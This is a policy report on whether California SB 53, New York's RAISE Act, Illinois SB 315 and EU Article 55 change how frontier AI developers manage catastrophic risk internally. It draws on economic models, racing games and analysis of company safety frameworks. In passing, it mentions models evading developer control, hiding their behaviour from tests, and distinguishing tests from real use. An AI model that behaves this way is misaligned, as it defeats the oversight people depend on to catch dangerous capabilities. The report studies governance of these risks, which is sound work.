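# Do mandatory rules change how AI companies manage catastrophic risk internally?

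## What do the rules require, and what would count as a change inside a company?

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that can do many different jobs, such as writing software, answering medical questions and summarizing contracts. Only a few companies have the money and computing power to train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and lawmakers call such companies frontier developers. Since 2025, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted or begun to apply laws that require frontier developers to look for ways their models could contribute to a disaster and to manage the risks they find.

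California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the statute in the online archive AGORA). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people could do enormous harm and still fall outside this definition.

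New York and Illinois use the same definition. Some legal summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), put New York's threshold at 100 people, but the amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets it at 50. The European term, "systemic risk", is broader and includes serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

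All of these laws produce documents, as their drafters intended. It is much harder to find out whether they lead to *integration*, meaning that a finding about catastrophic risk can change a product's design, schedule, budget or release. A company can assess its risks properly and on time every quarter without ever letting an assessment delay or stop a launch.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

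Suppose legislators worry that a model could help an amateur make nerve gas. They could order every developer to install a particular filter on chemistry questions. They could set a limit on how much any model on the market may raise an amateur's odds of success, and let companies decide how to meet it. Or they could order each developer to study how its own model might help such a person, write a plan for preventing it, and carry out the plan.

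In their 2003 article "Management-Based Regulation", the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three kinds of rule. Technology-based rules prescribe the measures a firm must take, performance-based rules prescribe the result, and management-based rules prescribe the planning. In their account, the choice depends largely on what the government can know. Prescribing measures makes sense when firms are similar enough for one remedy to suit them all, and prescribing results makes sense when inspectors can measure them. Management-based rules are for cases where firms differ too much for a common remedy and the outcome is hard to measure.

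Catastrophic AI risk seems hard to regulate either by measuring outcomes or by prescribing methods. Nobody can inspect a model and determine the probability that it will contribute to fifty deaths. Methods of testing and safeguarding change within months, and many of the people who understand them work for the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gives roughly this reasoning for SB 53. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. The weakness is that the people who write the plan answer to the same executives who want to launch on schedule.

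California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of SB 53 in draft, describes what the earlier bill would have required. Developers would have had to build in the ability to shut a model down, which is a prescribed measure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, which is a prescribed result, though a vague one. SB 53, by the same senator, has neither provision. The committee's analysis noted that the new bill set no particular standards for companies' plans, and this stayed true of the version Newsom signed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine American and international schemes, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding proposals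 failed and the ones that became law were modest and resembled what the industry was already doing.

### What each law requires

SB 53 requires a company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the risks of using its own models internally. But the statute only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company would probably comply even if it set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

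The penalty clause makes a company's framework binding, because failing to comply with it is now a violation that carries a fine. Previously, a company could have quietly dropped a promise it had made. It can still drop one openly, since the statute doesn't prohibit weakening the framework. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Some of SB 53 is disclosure law and has little to do with planning. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of the risk assessments and their results. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. They may not make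 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. They also may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a danger or a violation. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heavier duties, including the framework itself. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and make honest statements.

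New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the three statutes as built on one template. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois's final text, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), also allows 72 hours and is the only one of the three to require a yearly third-party audit. Both states forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement on file, which amounts to registration.

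Europe's version has two layers. The binding layer is Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a reproduction of the relevant article of the EU AI Act. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The article gives almost no detail on how. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is the work of independent experts: Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is absent from the list; CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reported at the time that Meta had refused. Refusing the Code does not release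 a company from Article 55. It has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. (Nor does signing settle the matter. CSET writes of a "presumption of conformity" for signatories, but Article 55 keeps that presumption for formal European standards, and the Code's drafters state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.)

The Code is also mostly management-based, with some prescriptive requirements. Signatories must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control (people no longer being able to direct, modify or shut down a system), cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They must also review their framework at least every 12 months, including any instances in which they failed to follow it and why. But each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which tier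 is acceptable. CSET thinks that requiring companies to set those criteria in advance offers some protection, because a company then cannot easily loosen its standards just before a launch.

In one respect, the Code governs a company's internal decisions more than SB 53 does. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarizes the Code's fourth commitment as deciding whether to continue developing, selling or using a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model unless the company's own framework does.

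| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ training operations, plus smaller models the Commission designates |
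| Core duty | Write, publish and follow own framework | Same | Same, plus yearly audit | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risk; secure the model |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

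California's starting date comes from the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), the two European dates from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European fine from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

The penalties differ far more than the duties. California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a European fine of €300 million. If companies respond to fines, the European rules should have the larger effect, and American rules would have to work mostly through publicity, the prospect of a lawsuit by a state attorney general, or employees who can now cite a legal text.

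### Four levels at which a company might change

A developer's testers might discover, two months before a planned launch, that the new model gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus. The law's effects inside that company could show up at any of four levels.

The shallowest change is in *documents*. A company that had a blog post or nothing now has a published framework with a passage on biological weapons. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, offers a template framework drawn from the EU Code and SB 53, including a procedure for deciding whether to proceed with development, release or use. A company could adopt that text in an afternoon, but only its documents would have changed until somebody used the procedure to make a decision.

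The next level is *people and authority*, which covers whether the head of testing has the staff and computing power to investigate the virus result properly, and whether she can hold up the launch or only write a memo to someone who can. Under the Code, signatories define and assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organization (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025, an index of companies' risk governance). A companion commitment covers resources for the people who hold those responsibilities. SB 53 has a smaller provision of the same kind, which requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risk and to share what comes through it with officers and directors every quarter. A case in which someone with a new risk title overruled a product manager is strong evidence of change at this level, while the title alone is weak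 evidence.

The next level is *decisions* on design, training and release. Whether integration exists depends on this level. For example, a company might delay a launch by three weeks, remove certain virology papers from the training data, or release a model with a filter it would otherwise have lacked. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

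The last is *actual risk*, the probability that people get hurt. A company can delay a launch and add a filter without reducing the danger, because the filter is easy to get around. It can also make a sensible decision based on bad measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Catastrophes are too rare for us to measure this risk by counting them, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as how long skilled testers take to break a safeguard before and after a change.

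A company can change its published framework without changing its release decisions, and it can change those decisions without changing the risk. Each of these is also harder for outsiders to observe than the last. Anyone can download a framework, but the evidence of release decisions mostly stays inside the company, and nobody can observe the risk itself. This makes it tempting to study only the documents and then draw conclusions about decisions and risk.

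### When does a rule deserve the credit?

If a developer postponed a model in February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, four kinds of evidence could help show whether the law caused the delay. Each has a problem when applied to AI.

Timing is the most obvious test of whether a rule caused a change. A change that follows a rule may be a result of it, while one that came first usually isn't. But laws have several dates. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and it took effect in January 2026; the EU's duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Companies prepare ahead, so an effect could appear anywhere in those periods, along with the effects of everything else that happened in them. A larger difficulty is that the central duty, to have a safety framework, was common practice in the industry before it was law. CSIS notes that 20 companies signed voluntary safety commitments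 at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily. Existing practice shaped the law to a considerable extent, so the mere existence of a safety framework at Anthropic or OpenAI isn't evidence that SB 53 worked. Duties that companies weren't already carrying out voluntarily are a better test. One example is the quarterly summaries on internal use, which companies had no state office to send to before SB 53 created the channel.

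*Comparison* with firms outside the rule would normally be the best way to isolate its effect, but hardly any similar firms are outside it. If covered companies doubled their testing budgets while similar uncovered companies did not, the rule would probably be the cause. Firms that train smaller models are exempt from the American laws, and firms that earn less than $500 million are exempt from the heavier duties, but both groups differ from OpenAI in ways that could explain the result without any law. Comparing jurisdictions helps little either, because models at this scale cost too much for a developer to train a separate version for each one, as CSET points out. A company that changes its training to satisfy the EU therefore changes it for everyone. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, will cover much the same companies as California's, so comparing the two states won't provide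 an uncovered group either.

Another source of evidence is *the firm's own account*, some of which the laws require. SB 53 requires a published justification for every material change to a framework, and the Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. But a company has reasons to slant these explanations, either crediting the law to look compliant or denying its influence to look conscientious. General statements ("we welcome regulation and have strengthened our processes") are very weak evidence. An account is stronger evidence when it names a particular decision, what the company would otherwise have done, and the clause that made the difference. It is stronger still when it comes from an internal record that wasn't written for publication.

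Finally, a change inside a company may have *rival causes*. An accident may make the company more cautious, a competitor's launch may speed it up, and worry about its reputation with customers or recruits may slow it down. The federal government has also acted on AI separately from California. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and the White House then briefly considered government review of the most capable systems before release. CSIS also reports that on June 12 a federal export-control directive barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a second model, Fable. Both restrictions came within six months of SB 53 taking effect. Anyone who simply counted restricted releases before and after January 2026 would attribute both to California's law, which would certainly be wrong for the June directive.

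Other causes can hide a rule's effect as well as imitate it. If competition is pushing every developer to cut testing time, a rule that keeps testing time steady has had an effect, but a before-and-after comparison will show no change. There will also be no event to date or announcement to quote. The evidence would have to come from inside the company, such as a budget request that was approved because someone in the meeting mentioned the statute.

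## Why might companies do too little on their own, and how could a rule change that?

The economic argument for mandatory rules is that even careful, honest managers who correctly add up their own company's costs and benefits would spend less on preventing a disaster than the public would want. A rule can change what a company does only if the company would otherwise have done something else, and it isn't obvious that AI companies need one. The largest developers had safety frameworks before any law required them, and OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes.

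### Who bears the harm

For ordinary product faults the argument is fairly weak. If an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the airline loses money and may switch to another developer's model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects competition to push developers hard to fix errors like this, because the first to solve them would win customers. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and favors compulsory insurance for catastrophes.)

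Most victims of a catastrophe are not the company's customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the example of a Volkswagen recall over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Similarly, someone poisoned with the help of a chatbot probably doesn't subscribe to it, so they can't respond by cancelling. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

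Courts could correct this by making the company pay its victims, but a company can't pay more than it has. In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. Another example in the paper is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage, because it could never lose more than the $100 million. Victims may also never sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source.

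*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. A company might well be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which favors regulation, but it knows its own models better than a regulator does, which favors letting it choose its precautions and holding it liable for harm. Management-based rules try to combine the two approaches.

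### The company's calculation

We can write the problem as a formula. Suppose a company chooses a level of safety effort, *s*, to make this total as small as possible:

*c(s) + p(s) × min(H, W) + q(s) × F*

Here *c* is the cost of the effort, *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm it would do and *W* is what the company owns. The expression min(*H*, *W*) is the smaller of the two. The last term is the chance of a penalty, *q*, times its size, *F*. Apart from that term, the formula is close to the one in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Society's version is *c(s) + p(s) × H*.

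Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the company is worth $100 billion, and a $1 billion safety measure would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The measure would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion, well above its cost, but would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $0.5 billion, because the company can lose no more than it is worth. Without a penalty or some other motive, the company will turn the measure down.

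The result depends heavily on *W*. In this example, a company with more than $200 billion to lose would pay for the measure voluntarily. Trout estimated in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, and that all four could pay a $20 billion judgment. The startups looked much more fragile, although Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown many times over. So the argument that companies could never pay for the damage is weaker when applied to the biggest developers than it first appears.

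The problem remains, though. Shavell's 1983 model also multiplies the company's loss by the chance that somebody sues. If that chance is one in five, even a company worth $1 trillion only breaks even on our measure. The formula also assumes that managers know *p*. If they believe the danger is a tenth of its true size, they will count only a tenth of the benefit.

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout concludes that competition distorts their decisions at least as much as limited assets do. I find this plausible as a guess about two people, but a thought experiment isn't evidence.

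### Rivals and the price of waiting

A company that delays a launch to run more tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Askell and colleagues describe how this can turn into a race to the bottom. One company trims its safety work to move faster, and the rivals that fall behind trim theirs to catch up. They may all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

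*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build AI as a game. Each team has some skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its system works safely with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose skill also ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams will then each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

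In the game, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. This result is awkward for laws that rely on disclosure. Publishing safeguards is different from publishing capabilities, but a report on a new model often does some of both. The game is very crude, though, because it models a single race, whereas real developers release a new model every few months and can recover from coming second.

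A little experimental evidence suggests that competitive pressure can lead to less safe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. However, they were playing a game, with no real company at stake.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers deciding how much computing power to put into making their models more capable. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a forecasting group's worked example. If one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6%. A developer acting alone therefore achieves about a quarter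 of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. This comparison matters more than the percentages themselves, which rest on assumptions that nobody can check.

Competition raises *c* in the company's calculation. Of the measure's $1 billion cost, perhaps only $200 million pays for engineers and testing, and the other $800 million is business lost to competitors who launched first.

### How large are the fines?

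Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at that rate. The European maximum is 3% of a company's annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth. For Anthropic, that would be roughly $2 billion at its third-quarter pace.

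The company in the example needed another $0.5 billion of benefit before the safety measure was worth buying. Avoiding a single American fine of $1 million would provide only one five-hundredth of that, even if the fine were otherwise certain. A European fine of $2 billion would provide all of it if the measure cut the chance of being fined by 25 percentage points. The European penalty could therefore plausibly change a large decision by itself, while a single American one could not.

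However, the American fines apply per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A company that ignored its own framework for a year might have committed one violation or several hundred. Closing the gap in the example would take 500 violations, each fined at the maximum.

A larger fine also doesn't necessarily lead to more safety. The term *q(s)* is based on the assumption that companies lower the chance of a penalty through safety effort. If officials mostly check whether documents exist and arrived on time, a $5 million compliance team could lower that chance as much as the $1 billion measure would, and a rational company would hire the team instead.

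### Routes that do not run through fines

A rule can work in several ways besides fines. If fines were the only way, one could mostly dismiss the American laws.

In theory, the most important way a rule could help is by setting *a common floor*. If every competitor has to take the same precaution, nobody loses business by taking it. The $1 billion measure then costs the company only the $200 million for engineers and testing, less than the $500 million it saves, so the company will adopt it without any threat of a fine. Some enforcement is still necessary, because each company has to believe the others are complying.

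OpenAI's behavior in August 2026 fits this reasoning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked the state to add requirements for monitoring models during development and for stronger security. OpenAI had just introduced its own safeguards at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that already pays for a precaution does better if its rivals have to pay too. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, gave a less flattering explanation in the same article, which is that expensive requirements would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

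The present laws may not set much of a common minimum, because companies still choose their own standards. A company that promises more in its framework than its rivals do still spends more than they do, and now faces a fine if it doesn't keep those promises. The EU Code comes closer to a common minimum, since every signatory has to finish a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

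A minimum level of safety investment also leaves companies free to race in other ways. In Gan's model, when all three developers must raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they put more of the remainder into speed, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, it falls to 4%. None of the laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU limits speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday errors and expressly excludes catastrophes. In that model, minimum standards raise safety investment, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

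*Internal allies* are another route. An employee who wants three more weeks of testing normally has to persuade her colleagues that a small probability outweighs a fixed launch date. If the company's framework promises the test, she can point out that skipping it would break the law, and the company's lawyers have a reason to back her. The size of the fine hardly matters here, since many managers won't knowingly approve something illegal even when the penalty is trivial. (Interview studies suggest that staff have used privacy law in this way.)

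A rule can also require *named responsible officers*. When a company loses $100 billion, its shareholders share the loss, and the manager who cut the testing short may have left years before. Trout suspects that managers in this industry give too much weight to short-term revenue. An officer whose name is on the risk assessment has a reason to ask questions, because her own career is at stake. But this only helps if she can also refuse to sign the assessment.

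*Disclosure* gives investors and courts information they can use. Shavell's 1986 paper shows why the courts could matter more than the fines. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law expects. In the example, a company that skips the $1 billion measure faces a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. If buying the measure counts as proper care, it removes that whole expected cost, rather than half of it as under strict liability, and the company breaks even. Published frameworks could help judges decide what proper care is, especially if several competitors have promised a precaution that the defendant left out, but it is uncertain whether judges will use them this way.

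Insurers might use the same documents. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that records of how an AI system pursues goals and what safeguards it has would let insurers base premiums on a company's precautions. This seems more promising for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, or 2% of the harm in the example. Trout also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

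The last route is *the power to hold up a release*. A week of Anthropic's revenue is about $1.3 billion. Delaying a new model would cost the company only part of that, since customers would keep paying for the old ones, but even a small part is far more than $1 million. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require are a weaker version, and SB 53 has nothing similar. A power like this can affect behavior even if officials never use it, because a company planning a launch has to allow for the possibility.

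### Are reputation, customers and staff enough?

Skeptics can reply that companies already have plenty of reasons to be careful. A developer whose model helped kill fifty people would lose customers and investors, and would probably face much harsher laws. *Operational Agency* observes that technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures as an advantage over competitors. Askell and colleagues, who made the case for under-investment, stress that companies consist of people who care what their products do. They treat companies as purely profit-seeking only to study a bad case. They also concede that being first may not be worth much in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes.

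*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose all their future profits in a disaster. When the danger is high enough, fear for their own survival can lead both to pause until safety research catches up, even without a regulator, but they race when it is low. The firms weigh the danger against their own profits, so a company might accept a 1% chance of disaster that would be intolerable to everyone else who would suffer from it. In the model, pausing becomes easier to sustain if the firms give any weight to the public's losses, so conscientious founders and staff make a difference.

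Staff do have power, because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses and unhappy researchers can leave for a competitor. But the best-known use of that power did not favor caution. When OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

Trout also lists signs that incentives weren't enough before the laws existed. Journalists reported that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and OpenAI disbanded the team working on how to control future, more powerful systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but this is weak evidence about companies because the survey asked about the field as a whole. The reports of late testing are stronger evidence, since those tests are meant to catch risks that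 customers can't see.

Drug companies also profit from being early to market, but they don't compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together have already made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Reputation does seem to keep other industries reasonably safe, but on this view the drug industry doesn't show that it can do so without rules.

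## What did AI companies write down once the rules applied?

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, before any American law required them to. Since then the largest developers have written fuller ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a second framework addressed to regulators. Some of the new text probably exists only because of the law, particularly the parts about AI that manipulates people. Much of the rest repeats what the companies had already written, and outsiders often still can't tell which test result would stop a launch.

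### The voluntary starting point

Anthropic published the first framework for managing catastrophic risk from AI, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy's levels were loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so more capable models would need stricter safeguards. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

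The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and most of the frameworks appeared around that date. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, and the dates show seven companies publishing their first one between February 3 and February 17, 2025. Nobody could have fined them for being late. A public promise and some peer pressure were enough to produce documents, so a burst of new documents before a legal deadline is only weak evidence that the law achieved anything deeper. (The promise didn't work on everyone. Six companies that had made it, including the French developer Mistral, still had no published framework in late 2025.)

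All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, and eleven described how the company protects its model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. But METR counted only whether each element was present, and a threshold can be too vague for any test result to clearly cross it.

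### How good were they?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted the criteria from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% if it gave decent information but left important gaps, and 100% if nothing could be improved. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

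The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The frameworks scored best on describing how the company decides whether to develop or release a model, which is one of the things that matter most for integration. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They scored much worse on who could challenge that decision. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored 10% or less on having anyone whose job is to push back against management.

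Stelling and colleagues deliberately graded the frameworks against a demanding standard, set by industries with decades of experience, and the median score was 18%. They graded only the text, so a careful company that publishes little would score below a careless one with a good writer. (They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.) The more useful number is 54%, which a company would score by copying the best existing passage on every criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Most companies had not improved that part of their frameworks in 2025, though they could have done so by adopting what others had already published.

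### What appeared near the deadlines

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. xAI published a revised framework on December 30 and changed its title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is almost the statute's term. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind published new versions of their frameworks between February and April 2026. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, about nine weeks before the European Commission gained the power to fine. The only earlier OpenAI framework in Zhu's collection is the company's Preparedness Framework, which was not written for regulators.

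Anthropic announced a new framework for SB 53. At launch, it covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. It used tiers to judge how capable a model is in each area. It also described how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years.

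Anthropic revised the tiers for every risk category in March 2026. In June it revised the thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for models that automate AI research, and in July it revised the AI research threshold again. Zhu found that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so outsiders can read the changelog but can't check it.

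OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of a framework for the EU Code of Practice, so European officials may have seen a fuller version. It covers four risks, three of which have three tiers each: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 when it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known threat, and Tier 3 when it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one or carry out the whole process without a human. For loss of control, a model reaches Tier 2 when it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably hide what it is doing from a variety of tests. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

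The document is less clear about what happens when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it doesn't state which tier is acceptable or which safeguards each tier requires. It decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI also describes one cautious practice, and may be committing to it. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when its tests couldn't rule that out.

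OpenAI's document doesn't identify who makes the decision, either by name or by job title. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes recommendations, and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for European purposes. For further detail, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. The document is much more specific about how it can be amended. Seven kinds of office-holder or body can propose a change, the legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary, and two boards review material changes.

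Internal use gets even less space. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released, and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. SB 53 more broadly requires a company to describe how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, and lists models that evade oversight as one example. Another risk is that an employee could use an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, which OpenAI's scope statement doesn't obviously cover.

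Anthropic covers internal models partly in its voluntary policy. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the policy has a rule for when the report covers an internal model. Anthropic changed this rule in April 2026. Zhu found the change in a marked-up copy of the policy that Anthropic published, but neither of the company's written summaries mentioned it.

### Why keep two frameworks?

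Both companies wrote new documents to satisfy the law, though they could have revised their existing frameworks instead. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations. The governance framework adds that the company's own policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on the law's computing-power thresholds. Anthropic similarly explained that its older policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators require.

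On a charitable reading, the legal frameworks restate companies' existing working policies in the terms and categories regulators use. The documents support this reading. Tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's new framework repeat, almost word for word, the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in its older framework (reproduced by METR). Anthropic changed its voluntary policy on July 8, 2026, and sixteen days later changed a tier in its compliance framework to match.

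A more suspicious reading is that the legal frameworks are written for regulators and are separate from the policies that staff use. OpenAI's text partly supports this reading too. Under the older framework, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The governance framework copies the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but leaves out these requirements. The legal department's central role in revising it also suggests that its main purpose is compliance.

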